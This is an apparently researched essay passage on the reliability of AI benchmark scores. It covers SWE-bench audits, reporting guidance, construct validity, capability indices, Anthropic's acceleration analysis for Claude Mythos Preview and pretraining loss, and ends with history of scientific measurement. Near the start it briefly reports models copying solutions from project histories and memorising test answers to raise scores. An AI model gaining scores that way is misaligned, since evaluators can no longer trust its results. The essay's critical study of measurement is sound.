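These experiments prove that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points this added to their scores. Faulty tests lower a score and memorised answers raise it, so the audit does not show whether 80.9% was too high or too low.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The company's AI-assisted review put the share at 27.4% and its human reviewers at 34.1%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according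 to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. But broken tasks can account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 27 points came from tasks with no known fault. Copying and memorisation may have inflated those results too.

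### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also report how the benchmark was reviewed, what was removed, which unstated requirements its tests enforce, what was done to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. They would give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. The norm would also cover companies' internal benchmarks.

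This requires more than the strict rule does, because a company can state its metric and method accurately without knowing that the tests are faulty. It would also have made OpenAI's audits more useful. OpenAI published the percentages but, as Ganhotra notes, not its labels for the individual tasks. With those labels, anyone who had kept results for each task could recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

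Auditing 138 tasks with six reviews each takes more than 800 expert reviews, which a small group running someone else's benchmark can't afford. It would be fairer to expect the benchmark's creators, or large companies that advertise their scores on it, to do the audit, and everyone else to say whether one exists.

### What reporting guidance asks for

The main US guidance is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it in January 2026 as a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and for evaluators not to generalise beyond what a benchmark covers.

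Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. The researchers ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. A single average, such as a 70% success rate, doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different tasks on each run. A buyer can keep tasks for people if the agent always fails them, but can't plan around failures that change from run to run.

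In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators that builds on NIST's. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators record nearly all the choices described above, along with the version of the test code and whether the model's safeguards were on. It also recommends that they keep full logs and check an LLM grader against human judgements on a sample of answers. Evaluators should adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, because otherwise the score will partly reflect how well they tuned the prompt to those questions. The network acknowledges that small evaluators may be unable to do all this, and does not say what they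 should do first.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for model reports, the documents that companies publish with new models. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. All the information must be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human comparison score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

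### Reports that don't explain their conclusions

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the checklist partly because many model reports did not explain how test results had informed the company's judgement of the danger. Reports from 2025 show the same omission. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, but OpenAI did not say what result would have led it to conclude that the model had reached that point. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area. It reported results from six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison and did not say what results would have changed its conclusion.

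A conclusion can be true even if the explanation for it is missing. After Meta reported low scores on some hacking tests, other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, and the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests didn't support it.

Under the checklist, companies should state, preferably in advance, which scores would count for or against a dangerous ability. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, so more testing is needed. The checklist assesses reporting, not test quality, so a report could earn full marks for clearly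 describing bad tests, and a well-reported score may still not support a broad claim about ability.

### Reasons to withhold details

Some details are dangerous to publish. A sample question about modifying a pathogen, for example, could help the people the test is meant to guard against. McCaslin and colleagues let a company leave such material out if it shows the material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. Companies can protect trade secrets in the same way.

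Leakage is a harder problem, because the openness that let outsiders audit SWE-bench Verified also let models memorise it. One answer is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST began a programme that tests models on data their developers never see, as MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes. Scale AI also withholds the data for a 600-question chemistry benchmark it developed with NIST's AI centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But outsiders can't look for faulty questions in a secret test, so they have to rely on whoever runs it.

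Government reviewers already see much that the public does not. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the same NIST centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Such reviewers can confirm that a company ran the tests it describes, but they may still miss faults, especially when rushed. Three experts independently reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and dozens of faulty tasks still got through. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that testing before a release sometimes happens under severe time pressure, and argues for showing more details to a wider pool of reviewers.

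A company that keeps its test questions secret should still disclose other details of the test. It can usually state the number of tasks, the number of attempts, the token budget, the model version and the margin of error without helping terrorists or competitors, or contaminating training data.

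## When a score does not measure the capability claimed

A company can disclose every test setting, use only sound questions and repeat the run until the average is steady, and still draw a conclusion the score doesn't support. Construct validity is how well a test fits the claim based on it. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as intelligence and anxiety. They came to treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a test, so the same score may justify a modest claim but not an ambitious one.

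### Three questions about GPQA

In the Stanford HAI policy brief, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the result is good evidence for the claim. Their main example is GPQA, which people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning.

Anthropic, for instance, has said that Claude has "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". Reasoning is a construct. GPQA consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, hard enough that educated people from other fields get most of them wrong even with web access. Random guessing scores about 25%. To conclude from a score of 80% that a model has "graduate-level reasoning", a reader has to assume that it worked out the answers instead of recalling them or ruling out implausible options. The reader also has to assume that science questions represent reasoning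 in general, and that a model able to choose an answer could have produced it.

Researchers can check these assumptions. They could ask the questions without the four answer options, or change the quantities in a physics question so that a memorised answer is wrong. They could also test whether models that do better on GPQA do better at graduate work in other subjects. *Measurement to Meaning*, the longer paper behind the brief, sorts such evidence by type, including content validity (whether the questions cover the ability) and external validity (whether the result holds in other settings).

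Narrower claims need less support. "The model scored 80% on GPQA-Diamond" needs only a full account of the test run. "The model can answer difficult multiple-choice science questions" also needs some reason to think that the benchmark's 198 questions are typical of such questions.

An exam score is better evidence of broad ability in a person than in a model. Someone who passes a graduate physics exam can usually also read a paper and explain a result, because people tend to learn these things together. A model trained on a large share of the world's text may have one of these abilities without the others.

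The brief's other example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against inferring from a high score on its problems that a model has expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. A model with a high score may still be capable of such reasoning, but the score alone doesn't show it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, describes a model that began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Those results are much better evidence of expert ability than contest scores.

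### What 445 benchmark papers left out

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines how often benchmark developers address these problems. A team led from the University of Oxford selected 445 papers on LLM benchmarks from the proceedings of leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Its 29 expert reviewers recorded what each paper set out to measure, what tasks and scoring it used, and how it supported its conclusions.

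About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring, and the reviewers considered nearly half of the definitions given to be contested. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models, and about 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Results are hard to compare when researchers don't define what they are measuring. One team's "safety" benchmark might count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, while another's counts mistakes in medical advice. A model could come first on one and last on the other without either team having made an error. Scoring can also mix two abilities. If a logic puzzle must be answered in a complicated format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong will appear bad at logic.

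The percentages describe only what papers contain, and a benchmark may be good even if its creators never argued for its validity. The review also weights obscure and famous benchmarks equally, so the figures don't show what share of the scores in company announcements comes from poorly justified tests. Still, given these figures, a reader can't assume that someone has checked a benchmark's validity, even if it comes from a leading conference.

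The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken "but not unfixable", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. Part of the explanation is that models' rankings can be more stable than their scores. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition benchmark. The models' accuracy fell by more than ten points on the new test, but they ranked in nearly the same order as before.

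LLMs are harder to rank because some have been trained on material resembling the test and others haven't. Hardt and colleagues have proposed giving every model the same training on a task before testing it, and found that rankings from different benchmarks then agree much better. This allows fairer comparisons of models' potential, but a buyer who wants to know what a model can do as sold still needs a test of it without the extra training.

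### Why a ranking cannot show a rate

A reliable ranking is enough to support the claim that one system is better than another, but not a claim about the rate of progress. Measurement theorists call a scale ordinal if only the order of its values means anything, as with finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences between values also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, as with temperature in degrees Celsius. Someone who says that progress has doubled is comparing the gain in one period with the gain in another, which requires an interval scale.

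Benchmark percentages may not measure ability in equal units, even though each point stands for the same number of questions. For example, suppose three models released a year apart are tested on ten-step problems, where a mistake in any step ruins the answer. If the steps are independent and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

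| Model | Steps correct | Errors per 100 steps | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20 | 11% |
| Second | 90% | 10 | 35% |
| Third | 95% | 5 | 60% |

The share of correct steps rose by 10 points and then by 5, so progress on that measure has slowed, while the share of correct whole answers rose steadily, by about 24 points and then 25. The error rate per step has halved each year, which is a constant proportional improvement. If the problems had 50 steps instead of 10, the same models would get roughly 0.001%, 0.5% and 8% of whole answers right, and progress would seem to be speeding up.

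All these figures are correct, and each company could publish its metric and method in full. Which figure matters depends on the use. A teacher who gives marks for working cares about how many steps are right, while a bank that wants a correct payment instruction cares about whether the whole answer is right. Concluding from any of these figures that "AI progress is accelerating" requires an argument that the chosen scale is the right one for the ability being measured.

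In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed "emergent abilities" that seemed to be absent in smaller language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how far each one was from the correct string, models improved smoothly with size. The sudden gain in usefulness could still be real, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the exact answer.

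### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Single benchmarks also cover too narrow a range to follow progress for long, and many pairs of models have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to get round both problems. It resembles the statistics that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Every model gets a capability, *C*, and every benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. The expected score is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference between them:

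expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The slope, *a*, sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

On the paper's original scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula gives expected scores of 85% and 93%. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, the scores would be 22% and 79%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 8 percentage points on one test and 57 on the other, so raw scores from different tests can't be plotted on one chart.

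Ho and colleagues estimated the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Their method can place two models with no benchmark in common on the same scale if scores from other models link the benchmarks.

The scale has no natural unit or zero. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would give the same predictions, and so would adding 5 to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and the public index rescales the numbers to make them easier to read. A rise of 14 points a year therefore means little by itself. A claim that the rate has doubled is more meaningful, because the ratio of two rates does not depend on the unit or zero.

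That ratio depends on the shape of the curve. The logistic function defines equal steps in capability as equal steps in the log-odds of success on a benchmark. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well while stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another, and nobody can observe capability directly to check which curve is right.

The method also assumes that one number can sum up a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on SWE-bench Verified than its index value predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. If a company concentrates on coding, its models' scores will rise faster on an index with many coding tests, even if the models improve no faster at anything else.

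There is some evidence that the index tracks more than the scores that go into it. It predicts the length of task that models can complete, as METR measures it, better than GPQA-Diamond scores do, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length against 75% for GPQA-Diamond. This doesn't show that the scale has equal intervals, since a scale with unequal intervals can still predict well over the range where there are data.

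Epoch AI has since looked for acceleration using four metrics. For three of them, two separate lines fitted the data better than one, with progress speeding up around the time in 2024 when companies began releasing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A single straight line best fitted the fourth metric, which came from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch suggests that the difference may arise because WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unusual conditions that companies' recent training has not focused on. If so, the claim that AI capabilities accelerated in 2024 is true only for some kinds of task.

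### How fast Claude Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is AI research automation that compresses two years of progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported gains above the previous trend, and the company had to decide whether the model had crossed that threshold.

Anthropic's version of Epoch's index includes internal benchmarks, so its values are not comparable with the public ones. Earlier Claude models had followed a straight line on this version. To measure an acceleration, Anthropic chose a breakpoint, a date at which one trend line ends and a steeper one begins, and divided the second slope by the first. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. *Overview*, an outside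 summary of the system card, reports that other breakpoints gave ratios as high as 4.3.

The range is so wide because a single strong model accounts for most of the change. Suppose, in round numbers, that the old trend was 15 points a year and the new model scores 6 points above it. If an analyst starts the second line six months before the release, those 6 points are spread over half a year. That adds 12 points a year, which makes the new rate 1.8 times the old one. If the line starts two months before the release, the same 6 points add 36 points a year, and the new rate is 3.4 times the old one.

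Anthropic's threshold corresponds to a slope ratio of 2, which lies inside the range from 1.86 to 4.3, so the choice of breakpoint could determine whether the ratio exceeds it. Anthropic instead concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold because the gains came from causes other than AI speeding up the company's research. It said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. The slope ratio cannot identify the cause of the gains, because a breakthrough would bend the line in the same way whether human researchers or AI made it.

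The evidence from later models was mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos. That would fit a one-off jump, but Opus 4.7 was the less capable model, so it is weak evidence of how fast the best models were improving. METR judged that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the rough doubling it reported in November. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

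On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without its trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), on the same forum, nostalgebraist questions the cause of the speedup. On the public index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did once, in late 2025. Few people credited OpenAI's speedup to AI agents, which were too weak at the time. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and that Anthropic got to it later.

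The cause matters in practice because the rate may stay where it is if a new training method raised it once, but may keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research. METR had inside access to Anthropic and evidence that the company redacted from the public report. Its judgement about the cause therefore deserves more weight than the chart alone would justify, although outsiders can't check that part of the argument.

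### Pretraining loss

In its first stage of training, called pretraining, an LLM learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Developers measure how well it has learned on text they held back. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in the text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

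loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

OpenAI calls this quantity log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on part of its own internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued that new abilities emerge as loss falls and predicted more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, defined partly by loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

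Loss doesn't saturate the way a multiple-choice test does, and it needs no grader. It is harder to compare between companies, because it is averaged over tokens and developers split text into tokens differently. If one system splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, its total loss is 900. A system that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 900 tokens will have a loss of 1.00 per token. That difference is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's, at 0.819, only because it uses the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested that companies avoid this problem by reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text.

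How loss relates to capability is in dispute. Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about and leaves out gains from later training. Loss also has an unknown floor, since some of the text is unpredictable even in principle. If the floor were 0.6, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.3, the same fall would remove a quarter. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring large gains in intelligence. If so, equal drops in loss would not mean equal gains in ability, even if loss measured prediction exactly.

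The thresholds are also not a tested theory. According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz adds that many other things improved along with loss, so the correlation between loss and mathematical ability doesn't prove that one caused the other.

Anthropic's chief science officer answered with the company's own loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which now supplies much of a model's ability. The figures below compare loss with Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. They come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's article.

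| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but have almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the index, so loss doesn't even rank finished models correctly. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The index has its own assumptions, but they would have to be badly wrong for these gaps to disappear.

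OpenAI's data also revived the argument about acceleration. Writing for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the pretraining losses of the company's 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. They call the acceleration "very striking" and discuss what further data would help interpret it.

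The ratio of 7.1 describes the loss correctly, but it does not show a sevenfold acceleration in ability. The slow early line averages two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, more than the fitted line falls in three years. As Mowshowitz points out, it then changed little for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2, except for a dip with the larger GPT-4.5. During that flat stretch, reinforcement learning raised OpenAI's models from 127 to 149 on the index. A low starting rate makes any later rise look large, and here the rate was low partly because loss did not capture most of what was improving.

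Some of the curve's shape may come from the way it was measured. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, and OpenAI concedes that the held-out text is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the change. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the whole acceleration.

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) faults METR for leaving this out of its report. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Better methods and a backlog of unused computing power could then have lowered the loss quickly without any help from AI. OpenAI likewise credits the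 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

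## Whether science requires measurement before acceptance

The history of science supports a strict rule of measurement before acceptance less than William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, suggested when he said that knowledge without numbers is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". People had a usable idea of temperature long before they had thermometers, and biologists accepted that species share ancestors on evidence that was mostly not numerical. People who want numbers before they believe a claim nevertheless often cite physics, and Thomson in particular.

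### Kelvin on hardness and electricity

Thomson made the remark in London in May 1883, in a lecture to civil engineers called *Electrical Units of Measurement*. He said that knowledge without measurement "may be the beginning of knowledge" but had scarcely reached the stage of science.

Thomson's example was hardness. Diamond cuts ruby and ruby cuts quartz, so mineralogists could rank materials, but without a unit they could not say how much harder one was than another. He added that nobody knew exactly what hardness was or how it related to strength. Engineers later developed methods that give hardness a numerical scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention. On such scales diamond is several times as hard as ruby, which the scratch test could not show. The ranking is still enough for a jeweller who only wants to know which stone will scratch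 the other.

Thomson thought electrical science had been in a similar state ten years earlier. Makers of undersea telegraph cables had been measuring electrical resistance since 1858, but most university laboratories took another 15 years to do so regularly. He doubted that any instrument seller of the early 1870s could have said whether the conductivity of the wire in a coil was within 60% of that of pure copper. By 1883, ordinary students could measure resistance to within about 1%.

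Thomson also credited Ampère, Ohm, Faraday and others with laying the foundations of the subject long before this. He was urging engineers and professors to improve their knowledge by measuring, but he did not tell them to disbelieve what they had not yet measured.

### Bridgman and the two thermometers

A stronger argument for the strict rule would be that a claim nobody can measure has no definite meaning. The American physicist Percy Bridgman came close to saying so in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He had produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down, so he had to work out what a statement about such pressures meant.

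Einstein's work also impressed Bridgman. Physicists had long talked about distant events happening "at the same time" without asking how anyone would tell. Einstein specified a procedure using light signals, and it followed that observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which events are simultaneous. Bridgman thought that physicists who had asked about procedures from the start would never have needed Einstein's revolution.

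Bridgman concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a view now called operationalism. Length, for example, is whatever one finds by laying a ruler end to end. Astronomers find the distance to the moon by timing light, and because that is a different operation, Bridgman held that it strictly defines a different concept. By the same reasoning, a mercury thermometer and an electrical thermometer measure two different things. Bridgman accepted using one name where two procedures gave the same results, but only as a practical convenience.

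The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that defining each concept by its measurement procedure would multiply concepts without end, when one of the aims of science is a simple and unified account of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), written by the philosopher Hasok Chang, also gives an objection from Donald Gillies. If a procedure defines a concept, nobody can ask whether the procedure is good. If "reasoning" meant whatever GPQA measures, it would be senseless to complain that a model had got its score by memorising answers.

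Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his slogan went too far. Later psychologists kept his practice of specifying a procedure for each concept but treated the procedure as a tool open to correction. This milder operationalism gives a good reason to ask a claimant for a method, but no reason to call a claim meaningless when the method is missing.

### How temperature became a number

Chang's history of temperature explains why measurement cannot always come first. To read a temperature from the height of a column of mercury, one has to know how the height depends on temperature. To find that out by experiment, one has to compare the height with known temperatures, which seems to require a thermometer that already works. Chang's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes it, is that investigators began with a crude standard, used it to build a better one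 that corrected the first, and repeated this several times.

People first judged temperature by touch. Anyone can feel that boiling water is hotter than ice, but touch is unreliable. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

Around 1600, investigators began to use thermoscopes, glass devices in which air or liquid expands when heated. A thermoscope has no numbered scale and shows only whether one thing is hotter than another. At first the only reason to trust it was that it usually agreed with touch, but once people trusted it, they could use it to correct touch in particular cases. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water. The thermoscope gives one reading for the water, so the difference must come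 from the hands.

Thermoscopes also let investigators look for events that happen at the same temperature each time. The liquid returned to nearly the same mark whenever ice melted, and to nearly the same higher one whenever water boiled, provided the air pressure did not change. Instrument makers in different cities could therefore reproduce both points.

A numerical thermometer divides the distance between the freezing and boiling points of water into equal degrees, which assumes that the liquid inside expands evenly. But different liquids expand differently, so when a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol thermometer made the same way reads about 44 and a water thermometer about 26. Just above freezing, water shrinks as it warms, so a water thermometer would even put temperatures in the wrong order. The physicist Ernst Mach argued that there was no fact about which liquid expanded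 most evenly until people chose one as the standard.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault chose between types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by requiring thermometers of the same type to agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed the density of the air, so he preferred air thermometers. Thomson then used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance, which physicists could use to correct the air thermometer.

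The reasoning is partly circular, because investigators could check the first instrument only against judgements they had made without it. Chang argues that this did no harm, because they could revise those judgements. Makers of AI benchmarks are in a similar position. When OpenAI's engineers decided that some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, they used their own judgement to correct an instrument.

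Measurements can also be badly wrong if nobody checks them in this way. In the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of his kilns, which were too hot for mercury-in-glass thermometers. He noticed that clay shrank in great heat and assumed that it shrank in proportion to the temperature. He then used the expansion of silver to convert his scale to Fahrenheit, which gave 21,877°F for one furnace. His method put the welding temperature of iron at 12,777°F, though pure iron melts at about 2,800°F.

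Wedgwood had a metric and a method, so he would have passed the strict rule. His scale put the melting point of silver about four and a half times as high as red heat. The chemist John Daniell could see without a better thermometer that this figure was wrong, partly because everyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red.

### Theory before numbers

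In "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science" (1961), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally accept a theory well before they can test it precisely, and that the road from law to measurement "can rarely be traveled in the reverse direction". Textbooks tend to present measurements as tests that a theory had to pass before scientists believed it, which Kuhn thought usually reversed the actual order.

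His reason was that an experimenter needs a theory to know what to measure and which disturbances to remove. Newton's theory describes an ideal pendulum, with a weightless string and no air. A laboratory pendulum has a string with weight and swings through air, so its motion will not match the theory's prediction until someone works out how much difference these make.

Kuhn's main chemical example was John Dalton's atomic theory. It implied that when two elements form more than one compound, the weights of one element that combine with a fixed weight of the other are in simple whole-number ratios. For the two oxides of copper, the ratio of oxygen should be 2 to 1, but the skilled chemist Joseph Proust had measured it as 1.47 to 1. Chemists who trusted Dalton's theory looked for errors in their techniques, and their improved measurements came closer to the predicted ratios.

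Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, explain how numbers can count against a theory even though scientists work to remove discrepancies between the two. That work looks dangerously like adjusting the evidence until it fits. Kuhn joked that there was a law by which "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". Most discrepancies disappear when researchers improve the apparatus or the calculation, but one that survives every such effort is evidence that something is wrong with the theory, or with what scientists believe about the world. Astronomers found Neptune because Uranus persistently departed from its calculated orbit. They could not have noticed this if they had predicted only that planets go round the sun.

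Numbers also make it possible to find errors in measurements. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge compared published values for the speed of light. Albert Michelson had measured 299,796 ± 4 kilometres per second, and Jean Mercier 299,700 ± 30. The values differ by only 0.03%, but that is much more than the stated errors allow. The accepted value today is 299,792.458, so Mercier was wrong by about three times his stated error.

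Kuhn wrote "rarely", and there are exceptions. In 1885 a Swiss schoolteacher, Johann Balmer, found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, and nobody could explain why it worked until Niels Bohr did in 1913. Even so, the physicists whose measurements Balmer used had relied on the earlier theory that light is a wave.

### Darwin's evidence for common descent

Charles Darwin argued in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that living species descend from common ancestors. Some of his best evidence consisted of comparisons without numbers. Most naturalists accepted common descent within about 15 years, although many continued to doubt natural selection, his explanation of how species change.

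The Galápagos and Cape Verde islands are both volcanic and have similar climates, but the species of the Galápagos resemble those of South America, and the species of Cape Verde resemble those of Africa. One would expect this if colonists had arrived from the nearest mainland and their descendants had changed, but not if species had been created to suit their surroundings. Darwin reached the same conclusion from anatomy, since the human hand, the bat's wing and the porpoise's paddle contain the same bones in the same arrangement.

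Darwin could not easily have tailored this evidence to his theory, because other naturalists had collected much of it for their own purposes. One of them, the anatomist Richard Owen, became a prominent critic. The theory also ruled out native land mammals on remote islands, since land mammals cannot cross a wide ocean. Darwin searched the records of old voyages and found no certain case on any island more than 300 miles from a continent or a large continental island. Many remote islands did have bats, which can fly there.

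Darwin counted things when a question called for it. To test whether plants could reach islands by sea, he soaked seeds of 87 kinds in salt water for 28 days, and 64 kinds still germinated. In another experiment, 18 of 94 kinds of dried plant floated for more than 28 days. He multiplied the two fractions to estimate that the seeds of about 14% of a country's plants could float for 28 days and still germinate. In that time, they would travel 924 miles at the average speed of Atlantic currents.

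Thomson raised the most serious numerical objection to slow evolution. In 1862 he calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that its crust had solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago, and he later narrowed the range to 20 million to 40 million. Darwin's theory seemed to need more time than that. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Thomson had stated his assumption that heat moved through the interior only as it does through solid rock, so his former assistant John Perry was able to find the weakness in it. In 1895 Perry pointed out that a partly fluid interior would allow a far greater age.

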